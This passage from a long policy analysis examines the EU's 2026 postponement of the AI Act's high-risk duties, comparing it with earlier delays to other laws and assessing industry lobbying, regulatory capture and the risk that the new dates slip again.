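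Fixed dates further reduce the incentive to wait. If companies expect the duties to start in December 2027 regardless, even those that were happy to wait in 2025 have a reason to hurry, because a late standard would leave them to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity. But this works only if companies believe the date will hold, and Parliament and the Council had just postponed the original date in 2026 because the standards were late.

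### What a sound readiness test would need

A legislature that wants to tie a duty to readiness can limit these problems. It should first name the deliverables that must exist, such as a published standard on human oversight and a staffed authority in each country. It should also check what the standards cover, because a published standard can still leave out important systems. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the AI standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

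Someone other than the institution that missed its deadline should judge whether the deliverables are ready. The AI Act's European Artificial Intelligence Board would be a poor choice because it represents the member states, some of which were also late. Lawmakers could have asked the Act's scientific panel of independent experts for a public opinion on the standards, though the panel would have needed more time and money for that work.

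The institutions responsible for the support should have a duty to finish it. The Commission cannot force CEN and CENELEC to agree on a text, but lawmakers could require the Commission to adopt common specifications if a standard is not ready by a set date. People also need some protection in the meantime, ideally from the parts of the law that do not depend on the missing support.

| What a readiness test needs | The Commission's proposal | The final law |
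|---|---|---|
| Named deliverables | Examples of support, but no required list | None, since the dates do not depend on readiness |
| An independent judge | The Commission would decide | Nobody has to confirm readiness |
| A duty to finish | No deadline for the Commission's decision, but a backstop date for the duties | Deadlines for some guidance, but none for the guidelines on Article 14 |
| Protection in the meantime | No new protection for job applicants | No new protection for job applicants |

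The final law requires the Commission to publish guidelines on combining the Act's requirements with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The Commission must also ask the standards organisations "without undue delay" for standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules. But only a recital calls for all support to be ready in due time, and a recital creates no obligation by itself. The binding deadlines mostly help manufacturers, and a recruiter who needs clear guidance on effective human oversight has no deadline by which to expect it.

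### Narrower alternatives to a general delay

The European Commission did not compare its proposal with other ways of dealing with late standards. It called the amendments technical and said in its memorandum that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept because the Act already contained a narrower option.

When the duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, the Commission had no power to fine their providers until August 2026. Lawmakers could have treated high-risk systems the same way, starting the duties on time and suspending fines until standards were available. A provider launching a hiring tool in September 2026 would then have been legally required to build in an override, and an authority could have ordered it to fix a bad one. The tool also would not have gained a legacy exemption. But careful companies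 would have spent money on compliance while others waited for the fines to begin, and a breach could still have led to lawsuits or broken contracts. A pause on fines also would not have solved the problem of countries without an authority.

Another narrower option would have been to postpone the duties but keep the original cut-off for the legacy exemption. Companies would have had the same extra time to wait for standards, but systems launched during the delay would not have become exempt.

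Lawmakers could also have started each requirement six months after its own standard appeared. Quality management would then have become binding in April 2027. One drawback is that the Act's requirements overlap. A quality management system has to include risk management, for example, and the standard on that may come later. Providers would also have faced separate start dates under a law meant to simplify compliance.

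The most practical alternative was probably to start selected duties on time. From August 2026, employers could have told workers and applicants about high-risk systems, suspended a system when they had reason to think it presented a risk, and kept any logs it already produced. Companies can do all of this without a harmonised standard and before an authority is ready to inspect.

The duty to assign a competent overseer is a harder case. Without Article 14, an employer might appoint a recruiter to oversee a tool that gives her no way to understand or reverse its ranking. She would be responsible for decisions she could not control, so there is a good argument for starting this duty together with Article 14. There is no comparable argument for postponing the duty to tell applicants that an AI system helped to reject them. If they were told, they could at least ask a person to look at their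 applications again.

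## Does the delay have an end, and have earlier postponements held?

The Omnibus sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028, and the duties start then without further action. This supports calling the delay a recalibration. But the AI Act had fixed dates before, and Parliament and the Council moved them. How far to trust the new dates depends on how firmly they bind and on what has happened to other laws after a first postponement.

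### Four ways to postpone a duty

| Type of delay | When the duty starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed new date | On a day written into the law | The Omnibus |
| Readiness condition with a backstop date | When support is available, or on the backstop date if that comes first | The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus |
| Readiness condition without a backstop date | Only when support is available | Duties to use the EU's medical device database |
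| Suspension without a date | When somebody decides to end the suspension | EPA's indefinite postponement of its toxic waste rules in 1981 |

A fixed date helps everyone plan. A provider knows when its hiring tool needs an override, and a government knows when its inspectors need to be in place. But the date stays the same whether the standards are ready early or late.

A pure readiness condition avoids that mismatch, but may never be met. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, several duties to enter information in the EUDAMED database start only some months after the Commission confirms that the relevant part works. The Commission had planned to have EUDAMED running in 2020, but the first of these duties became binding in May 2026. The condition produced this six-year delay automatically, without legislators voting for it.

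A condition also has to be tied to the right causes of delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers late enforcement structures in the member states a bigger cause than late standards, because the structures are legally necessary and the standards are voluntary. A condition tied only to standards would therefore miss part of the problem. Yet if the duties could not start until all 27 member states had working authorities, the slowest one would delay them everywhere.

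A backstop date limits the wait, but people who prefer a late start only have to hold out until then, and companies may treat it as the real date from the beginning. Legislators can also move a backstop as easily as any other date.

The four types also differ in who has to act. With a fixed date, the duty starts by default, so its opponents need a new law to stop it. Under an indefinite suspension, the duty doesn't start unless its supporters win a decision. A readiness condition lets whoever certifies readiness decide when the duty starts. On this measure, the Omnibus compares well with everything except a shorter fixed delay.

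### Why a fixed date can move again

Recital 40's aim of avoiding further delays is evidence of what the European Parliament and Council intended in July 2026. It does not prevent them from adopting a third set of dates in 2027, because a legislature cannot bind its own future decisions.

A second postponement would need a proposal from the Commission and a majority in both the Parliament and the Council. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay by the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the hiring duties start.

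But the EU can move much faster when a deadline is close. In 2025, it postponed two sustainability laws about seven weeks after the Commission proposed doing so. Later that year, it took about nine weeks to postpone its deforestation law for a second time. On a similar schedule, the Commission could propose a new date for hiring tools as late as around the end of September 2027. If it proposes no delay in the winter of 2026, that would therefore be weak evidence that the date will hold.

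### What repeated delays would add up to

A simple model shows how much the risk of renewal matters. Suppose every postponement lasts D months and, each time a new date approaches, legislators postpone it again with probability p. The first delay is certain, since it has already happened, and it adds D months. The second happens with probability p, so it adds pD months on average. The third needs two renewals in a row and adds p²D, and so on. The expected total is:

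D + pD + p²D + p³D + … = D / (1 − p)

For the duties on hiring tools, D is 16 months, counted from 2 August 2026.

| Chance of renewal each time (p) | Expected total delay | Corresponding start date | Chance of at least two renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 months | December 2027 | 0% |
| 0.1 | About 18 months | January 2028 | 1% |
| 0.25 | About 21 months | May 2028 | About 6% |
| 0.5 | 32 months | April 2029 | 25% |
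| 0.75 | 64 months | December 2031 | About 56% |

The expected total is an average over possible futures. At p = 0.5, the duties have an even chance of starting on time in December 2027, and the delay has a one in four chance of reaching 48 months or more. The expected total grows slowly while p is small and very quickly once p passes a half.

The model assumes that every delay has the same length, that p never changes, and that the duty eventually starts in its original form, all of which are doubtful. The chance of renewal could fall once the standards exist. If it were 0.5 for the first renewal and 0.25 for every later one, the expected total would drop from 32 months to about 27. The chance of renewal could also rise, because companies that have seen two postponements have less reason to prepare for a third date.

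The last assumption matters most. Suppose that each time a date approaches, legislators postpone the duty with probability p, repeal it with probability q, and otherwise let it start. The chance that the duty ever starts is then (1 − p − q) / (1 − p). With a 25 per cent chance of another postponement and a 10 per cent chance of repeal, that is about 87 per cent. An average delay in months would leave out the other 13 per cent of cases, in which the duty never starts.

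The model also leaves out permanent exemptions, because it measures only time. The cut-off for the legacy exemption is now the application date, so a second postponement would permanently exempt another group of systems unless lawmakers separated the two dates.

Nobody can calculate p for the AI Act. Earlier postponements give at least a rough idea of what can happen.

### What became of earlier postponements

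| Law | Reason for the first delay | Length | Did legislators postpone it again? | Did they later cut duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II (EU financial markets) | Data systems not ready | 12 months | No | Some, from 2021, after the duties had applied for three years |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | The pandemic | 12 months | Not the general date, but they extended the deadline for older devices by up to four years and seven months | No large cuts before the Commission proposed simplifying the law in December 2025 |
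| Deforestation Regulation (EU) | Companies and countries not ready | 12 months | Yes, by 12 months | Yes, together with the second delay |
| Sustainability reporting and due diligence directives (EU) | Time to rewrite the duties | 24 months for reporting, 12 for due diligence | Due diligence only, by 12 months | Yes, before most of the duties applied |
| AI Act (Colorado) | No agreement on amendments | 5 months | Yes, by 6 months | Yes, before the law took effect |

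#### Financial markets: a delay that held

MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, tightened the EU's rules on trading and investor protection after the 2008 financial crisis. It was due to apply from 3 January 2017. The EU's securities regulator had to collect data on around 15 million financial instruments from about 300 trading venues, and it warned that neither national authorities nor firms would have their systems ready. Parliament and the Council postponed the date by a year, and the rules began to apply on 3 January 2018.

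The delay covered the whole package, including investor protection rules that did not depend on the new data systems, but it still ended on time. The AI Act delay is also broader than its reason justifies.

In 2021, the EU dropped or suspended some MiFID II duties to help the economy recover from the pandemic. For example, it suspended and later abolished reports on how well trading venues executed orders. Firms had already been producing these reports for years, so lawmakers could judge whether anyone used them. Parliament and the Council have no such experience of how Article 14 works for hiring tools.

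#### Medical devices: the general date held, but the exemption grew

The Medical Device Regulation followed a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. Parliament and the Council postponed its application from May 2020 to May 2021 because hospitals, manufacturers and authorities were busy with the pandemic, and the new date held.

The deadline for older medical devices did not hold. Manufacturers could originally keep selling many devices under certificates from the previous law until May 2024. In 2023, Parliament and the Council extended this period to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, because there were too few notified bodies to reassess all the devices in time and hospitals could have run short of some of them. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply for a new assessment by May 2024 and make no significant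 changes to the device's design or purpose, among other conditions.

This case shows that whether the headline date holds is not enough to judge a postponement. The new rules had formally started, but patients could still receive devices that nobody had assessed under them. The same could happen with the AI Act if its duties start in December 2027 but most of the hiring tools on sale are exempt. The exemption for medical devices at least has an end date and requires manufacturers to work towards compliance, whereas the AI Act's exemption for private buyers has neither an end date nor such a requirement.

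#### Deforestation: from a new date to new duties

The Deforestation Regulation requires companies to show that products such as coffee, cocoa, beef and wood do not come from recently deforested land. It was originally due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2024. The first postponement changed little except the timetable. VATupdate's *EU Deforestation Regulation now postponed by 12 months* (2025) reports that the date moved to 30 December 2025 and that lawmakers discussed adding a "no-risk" category of countries but dropped the idea.

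In late 2025, the Commission proposed starting the Deforestation Regulation as planned, with a grace period for large and medium companies. Parliament and the Council preferred to postpone it for everyone by another year because of concerns about operational readiness and the technical complexity of the new information system, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU changes to Deforestation Regulation reach the finish line*. *EU Countries Approve Another Year-Long Delay to Deforestation Regulation* reports that many of those pressing for the delay had complained of a lack of preparedness. The earlier one-year delay had not solved this problem.

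This time the duties changed too. EY's *EU Deforestation Regulation application postponed to 30 December 2026* (2026) explains that small and micro operators can file a simplified declaration instead of the full due diligence statement. Companies further down the supply chain no longer have to file statements, though the larger ones must still register, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*.

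Lawmakers also told the Commission to review the law's burden by 30 April 2026, four months after the amendment entered into force (Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* (2025)). Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* warned that the review could lead to another change before the rules applied, so companies were preparing for duties that might not last the year. Dozens of major companies had opposed the second delay.

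The third date looks much firmer. In *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, Condon (2026) reported in September that beef leaving Australia by sea from October would have to comply because it would reach Europe after the rules started. The EU had meanwhile removed cattle hides and leather from the law's scope. On 2 December 2026, Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) still gave 30 December as the start date for larger companies and 30 June 2027 for most small and micro businesses.

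Even so, two extra years did not make every government ready. According to Matheson, an Irish law firm, the Irish government had published a bill on enforcement powers and penalties only as a draft in August 2026, and parliament had not yet passed it. If the high-risk AI duties must wait until every country is fully prepared, two years may not be enough for them either.

#### Sustainability: a delay meant to make room for cuts

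Two other EU laws require large companies to report on their environmental and social impact and to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental harm. In February 2025, the Commission proposed narrowing both laws. It separately proposed postponing them while Parliament and the Council negotiated the changes. The postponement became Directive (EU) 2025/794 that April and was soon nicknamed "stop the clock".

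The EU openly postponed its sustainability rules to spare companies from preparing for duties that lawmakers might soon remove. In February 2026, lawmakers did remove them for many companies. They limited sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The original law had covered companies from roughly 250 employees. They also restricted the due diligence duties to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and delayed the start of those duties by another year, to July 2029.

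Those changes show that a fixed date provides little protection when the duty that takes effect on it is still open to negotiation. A defender can say that the Commission was honest about the sequence, because it published the cuts alongside the delay and so made clear what the extra time was for.

#### Colorado: a law replaced before it started

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the closest of these laws to the EU AI Act in content, because it also regulated high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to start in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to move the start date to the end of June 2026.

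The law never took effect. It faced a legal challenge in federal court and significant criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* finds that it also drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes.

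Consumers keep certain rights, including the right to notice, and the state must now write detailed rules, which was previously optional. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the result as the product of several years of negotiation between supporters of stricter rules and people worried about their cost. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is more critical and describes the result as a repeal of significant portions of the original law, combined with a further delay.

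Colorado legislators first postponed their AI law in the hope of settling a disagreement later. There was no standard to finish or database to build, and giving companies and authorities more time to prepare could not have ended the argument. The AI Act delay has a better reason, because people can check whether a standard has been published.

### South Korea started the law and held back the fines

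South Korea, by contrast, let its AI Basic Act take effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, with duties for "high-impact" AI that include human oversight. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could learn how to comply.

Korea's approach resembles the pause on fines that the EU could have used for high-risk systems. The duties bind Korean companies from the start, and a company that launches a system during the first year gets no permanent exemption.

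The Korean model is easier to copy in a country with low fines. The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, less than €20,000, so delaying fines removes little pressure on a large company. The model also has a weakness, because the grace period is a matter of enforcement policy and the government can extend it without a vote in parliament. The EU's fixed dates avoid this problem.

In 2025, the Commission proposed a grace period for the EU's deforestation law. Parliament and the Council replaced it with a full postponement, so they knew of the softer option several months before they agreed on the AI Act delay.

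### How much the earlier cases prove

In three of the five postponed cases, legislators moved a main application date for a second time, and each time they also cut duties. The set is small and hand-picked, so three in five is not a sound value for p in the formula, where it would give an expected delay of 40 months for hiring tools. These postponements are well known partly because they were controversial. A technical regulation whose date moved once and then held attracts few articles and is easy to leave out.

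The cases are not independent either. The second deforestation delay and the changes to the sustainability directives came from the same EU institutions, during the same campaign to simplify business regulation, so they are better evidence about politics in Brussels in 2025 than about postponement in general. It is also hard to tell whether delaying a law leads to cuts, because strong opposition could cause both. In that case, the law would have been weakened even if it had started on time.

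Some earlier postponements held and others did not, and a fixed end date does not determine which will happen. The reason for a delay is a better, though imperfect, guide. The EU delayed MiFID II to allow time for a specific technical task, and the delay ended when the task was done. It delayed the sustainability directives so that it could rewrite them, and then did so.

The official reason for delaying the AI Act makes the delay more like MiFID II's. But the Deforestation Regulation looked much the same in January 2025, when it had been postponed once, to a fixed date, for reasons of readiness, and its main duties were intact. Within a year, the EU had postponed it again and reduced its duties. Someone who judged the first deforestation delay a harmless adjustment would have had good evidence, but would have been wrong about what came next.

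One difference could help the AI Act. Parliament and the Council have already used the Omnibus to amend the law's substance, so some of the pressure for changes may have eased. But it is equally possible that companies that got some of what they wanted will push for the rest.

### Pressure for another delay or a wider revision

Most of the criticism published since July 2026 is about the AI Act's design and contains no request for another delay. Raposo argues that standards meant for fields as different as health care and policing will be close to meaningless in some of them, and that there are still few notified bodies able to assess a product under several laws. In her view, the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) asks what happens when rules become too complicated to work as intended, and suggests that the Omnibus may have complicated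 them further.

Neither argument supports waiting longer. If the design is at fault, a second delay would fail for the same reason as the first. But Raposo also expects that some providers could still be waiting for a standard when the new date arrives, in which case they would ask for more time.

There are signs that she may be right. In October 2026, Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant who teaches AI law at Tallinn University of Technology, said that member states were still setting up their market surveillance authorities and the Commission was still issuing guidelines (Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026)). Both problems helped cause the first delay.

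The Commission is nevertheless preparing for December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has published a draft template for the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that certain deployers must carry out before they use an Annex III system. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test the template. This suggests that it has not already decided to move the date, although it was also preparing guidance in 2025 while it drafted the first delay.

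Some political pressure opposes further delay. Uuk reports on an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on the most powerful AI models. Those rules have applied since 2025, so the letter does not directly defend the postponed ones. Still, leaders who accept its argument would find it awkward to propose more time for high-risk systems.

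A wider revision is a more realistic prospect than a bare change of date, because the Commission has several occasions for one:

- Its 2026 work programme scheduled a review of how the AI Act is being implemented for the third quarter of that year, according to the trade association techUK's *EU Commission announced 2026 Work Programme*.
- A "digital fitness check" will examine the combined effect of the EU's digital rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the planned date for its adoption.
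- The Commission's programme for 2027 includes a package on digital transformation, simplification and copyright in the second quarter, as the Czech outlet Update EU's *EU slibuje méně regulací, přesto chystá nové návrhy* reports.
- A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation and other laws, was still awaiting final approval when the AI Act changes were published in July (Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026)).

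In November 2026, the Commission announced that Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, intends to pursue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of EU digital legislation (European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*). At a press conference, her colleague Valdis Dombrovskis named digital markets among the simplification priorities for 2027. These plans do not mention a second postponement of the high-risk duties, but Maroš Šefčovič said at the same press conference that the Commission could bring forward initiatives outside its programme if necessary, according to Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak*.

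The new date is probably most at risk in September 2027, when the standard on human oversight may only just be coming out. If the standard is delayed further, providers of hiring tools will be able to make the same case for more time that succeeded in 2026, and a fast-tracked postponement could still become law before December.

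## Who asked for the delay, and should that affect the judgement?

In 2025, European chief executives, American technology companies and several politicians called for a pause in the AI Act. A year later, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules. Critics believe those calls caused the delay. Even if they are right, a delay that companies want can still be sensible, so the judgement depends on what the companies asked for and whether people with less to gain agreed.

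### Who wanted time, and who wanted fewer duties

The best-known request is the "Stop the Clock" letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reported that 46 executives backed it, including some from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They urged the Commission to propose a two-year pause for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems while guidelines and standards were still in development.

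The executives said the pause was for "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". These purposes are in tension, because a company that needs two years to prepare for a rule can't know what to prepare for while lawmakers are rewriting it.

A separate group of founders and investors asked for a pause until the law was clear. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they cited Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had argued that continuing under these conditions could make Europe fall behind in technology. Out-Law (2025), a legal news service, reports that the Polish government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law. The proposal followed the example of the EU's postponement of its sustainability rules. The EU used that postponement to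 make room for cuts to those rules, so it is unclear whether Poland wanted only a delay.

The large American technology companies made many of their requests through trade associations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) collects statements from both, several taken from responses to the Commission's public call for evidence. CCIA wanted to delay the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or technical standards became available. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American firms, asked for at least 12 months after publication of the harmonised standards, but only for the high-risk rules. Meta wanted a pause to allow "meaningful reforms".

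Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, the law professor Thibault Schrepel writes that Draghi worried the EU was moving too fast without understanding the drawbacks of its rules. Finished standards would not remove that worry, because it is about the duties themselves.

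The US government's role is harder to document. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025. Verdict (2025), a business news site, cites reports that the US Mission to the EU lobbied against the code of practice for general-purpose models. According to other reports, the US government asked the EU to stop enforcing the Act altogether. These accounts are second-hand, and the duties for general-purpose models started on schedule.

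The table compares the main requests from companies with the final law.

| Who asked | Time | Fewer or lighter duties | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Two years, including for general-purpose models | "Further simplification" | 16 and 12 months for high-risk systems, nothing for general-purpose models |
| CCIA | At least 12 months after support is available | None in the quoted request | Fixed dates |
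| DigitalEurope | At least 12 months after the standards | No registration of AI systems | Fixed dates, and registration with a shorter form |
| Meta | A pause of unstated length | "Meaningful reforms" | Fixed dates and some lighter duties |
| Dot Europe, another association | None in the quoted request | No registration of systems that providers classify as not high-risk | Registration with a shorter form |
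| Google | None in the quoted request | Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks on all AI systems and general-purpose models | Permission where strictly necessary |

The companies got less than they asked for. If the reference to the human oversight standard appears around September 2027, Article 14 would have applied from September 2028 at the earliest under DigitalEurope's formula, nine months after the date now in the law for hiring tools. But lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get, so a partial success doesn't prove that lawmakers resisted them.

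### Objections and conditions

On 9 July 2025, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) responded to the calls for a pause by opposing any delay. Its signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and nine individual experts. They accused industry of being mainly responsible for the delay in standards that it used to argue for a pause. They also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, which is meant to give civil society a formal say in how the Act is applied.

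The EU's data protection bodies took a position between the two camps: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) dates their joint opinion to 20 January 2026. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the aim of solving practical problems with the Act, provided that simplification did not lower the protection of fundamental rights, but supporting that aim does not amount to endorsing a 16-month delay.

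Lawmakers accepted some of the specific requests from the EDPB and EDPS, which Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* summarises. Parliament and the Council kept the duty for providers to register systems that they classify as not high-risk, as the two bodies had asked. The final law also follows their request to allow the use of sensitive data for bias checks only where strictly necessary. They wanted companies to remain obliged to ensure AI literacy among their staff, but the final law contains only a softer duty to support it.

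Some members of Parliament objected to other parts of the package as well as the dates. Lagodinsky told Soares that moving AI rules into product laws would be "very dangerous", because those laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the internal market committee, defended the May 2026 deal. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* quotes her as saying that the EU was "not weakening any safety rules" but clarifying them for companies.

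### How the Commission came to propose a delay

The Commission did not immediately agree when companies asked for a pause. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that in early June 2025 Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, and that she later promised a decision by the end of August. When the chief executives' letter appeared on 3 July, the Commission was not ready to accept a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

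On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft did not change the AI timetable. Nine days later, the Commission proposed a delay. Either the Commission decided very late or the outlet had seen an incomplete draft.

This sequence could mean that the Commission gradually gave in to lobbying, or that officials were responding to the standards falling further behind schedule as August 2026 approached. We can't tell which from the dates alone, because lobbying pressure and the delays to the standards grew over the same months.

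### How much access did companies have?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs. The European Environmental Bureau's *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026) appears to give the same count in more detail. It reports that 40 per cent of meetings held by Commissioners' cabinet members (their close advisers) were with companies and 29 per cent with business associations. The count seems to cover all Commission business, not AI in particular. It also measures how often people met, not what they discussed or whether the meetings changed anything.

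Accounts of a later Corporate Europe Observatory report disagree on some figures. For Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner responsible for simplification, The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) gives 182 business meetings out of 184, or 99 per cent, while Política Argentina's *Un informe advierte la captura empresarial sobre la agenda desreguladora* gives 92 per cent. Transparency International's EU office looked at his team's meetings since 2024 and found that 82 per cent were with business. Business has a large majority in all three figures, but they differ too much to support an argument that depends on the exact share.

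The "reality checks", workshops that the Commission exempts from its usual transparency rules, are more relevant to the AI Act. The Good Lobby reports that business representatives made up 79 per cent of participants on average across 22 such workshops, and that eight workshops had no civil society participants. Vranken told Soares that only one of the 11 or 12 participants in a Commission consultation on AI policy came from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the organisers of one reality check ran an electronic poll on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

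These workshops appear to have shaped the text. An academic commentary published by Jean Monnet Saar concludes from the Commission's staff working document that problems stakeholders raised in workshops became the basis for specific amendments.

A defender of the workshops can argue that the Commission has to ask the people who must comply, because only the maker of a hiring tool knows how long it takes to build an override. But the maker is a poor source on what the override is worth to a rejected applicant, and a poll about costs to industry won't provide that information. The companies' attendance is therefore a smaller weakness of the reality checks than the Commission's failure to ask what such safeguards are worth to the people they protect.

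Another sign of effort is the digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying, which rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports these figures from another study by the same two campaign groups. They cover lobbying on all digital laws, including several that matter more to large platforms than the rules on hiring tools do.

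### How well did the Commission check its own case?

The Commission prepared no full impact assessment for the AI proposal, although the signatories of EDRi's letter had asked for one. According to Política Argentina, Corporate Europe Observatory found a new impact assessment for only one of the ten omnibus packages of 2025, so omitting one was common practice.

The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling of another omnibus, the one that cut the EU's sustainability rules, as ABC Color's *La CE escuchó sobre todo a empresas y EE.UU. al relajar normas* (2026) reports. The Commission had called the matter urgent, skipped the impact assessment and the usual public consultation, and held a closed round table instead. About two thirds of the 110 participants were companies or business associations. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not sufficiently justified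 departing from its Better Regulation rules on preparing laws.

That finding applies only partly to the AI Act. Before proposing the AI omnibus, the Commission held a public consultation and a call for evidence, so opponents of a delay had a chance to respond. The closer parallel is the lack of an impact assessment, which could have compared the general delay with narrower options.

The delay can be right even if the procedure behind it was weak, but its defenders then have less evidence to support it. If the Commission had estimated how many hiring tools would not be covered by the rules and how many companies could have complied in August 2026, outsiders could check its reasoning instead of guessing at its motives.

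The Commission is revising its Better Regulation rules after the Ombudsman's finding. In August 2026, it told critics that it would strictly limit exceptions and prepare more impact assessments, according to EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026). Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a study for Transparency International EU, object that the planned revision would let a single Commissioner grant exemptions from consultation and would not require balance in reality checks. If they are right, the Commission could propose a second AI Act delay on no better evidence than it had for the first.

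### Was this regulatory capture?

In its guidelines, the Commission tells officials to consult widely to avoid "regulatory capture", in which particular groups skew the conclusions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), as occurring when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

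Anyone who alleges capture in this sense has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it would without the industry's influence. Since the wording of Article 14 survives, only weak capture is a plausible charge here.

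Companies asked in writing for a delay, so their intent is easy to establish. It is much harder to show that the delay moved policy away from the public interest, which is the point in dispute. Critics would have to prove that harm before they could establish regulatory capture, so they cannot use the charge of capture to prove that the delay was harmful.

Whether industry lobbying caused the delay is also uncertain. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's text with the companies' demands. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that, of eight changes examined, seven closely matched industry positions. Only three of the eight concerned the AI Act, and the comparison used the Commission's proposal, before Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty. A match can also arise without influence, since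 DigitalEurope and the Commission could each have seen that there were no standards and concluded that the rules should wait.

Verdict argues that postponing a rights law after an intense lobbying campaign looks like capture. Better evidence of capture would be official documents showing that the Commission expected companies to be ready in August 2026 but gave in to the lobbying anyway, or a further postponement after the standards were published. Benefits to companies that the official reason doesn't explain would also be evidence, and there are some, notably the open-ended exemption for systems launched during the delay. But no company asks for that exemption in the statements in the table, so it may have resulted more from careless drafting than from lobbying.

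### What does the source of a demand prove?

Defenders of the delay can argue that the chief executives' interest in a pause doesn't make the standards any less late. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy, just as a dentist who earns money from a filling may still be right that the tooth needs one.

The reply is that patients worry about the dentist's income because they can't see the hole in their tooth. When people can't check a claim themselves, the interests of the person making it are evidence of how far to trust it. Once an X-ray has shown patients the hole, they no longer need to consider the dentist's income.

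Anyone can confirm in the Official Journal that the AI Act lacks a published standard, so it makes no difference that companies were the ones to complain. There is no such check on a company's claim about how much early compliance would have cost or how many months it needed to redesign a product. The source should therefore affect how much weight those claims get, especially since there was no impact assessment.

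#### An example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change someone's mind about a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the original odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone initially assigns a 50% probability to the claim that the high-risk rules were not ready to work in August 2026. This probability and those below are invented.

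| Evidence | Chance if the rules were not ready | Chance if they were ready | Likelihood ratio | New belief that they were not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ask for a delay | 95% | 85% | About 1.1 | 53% |
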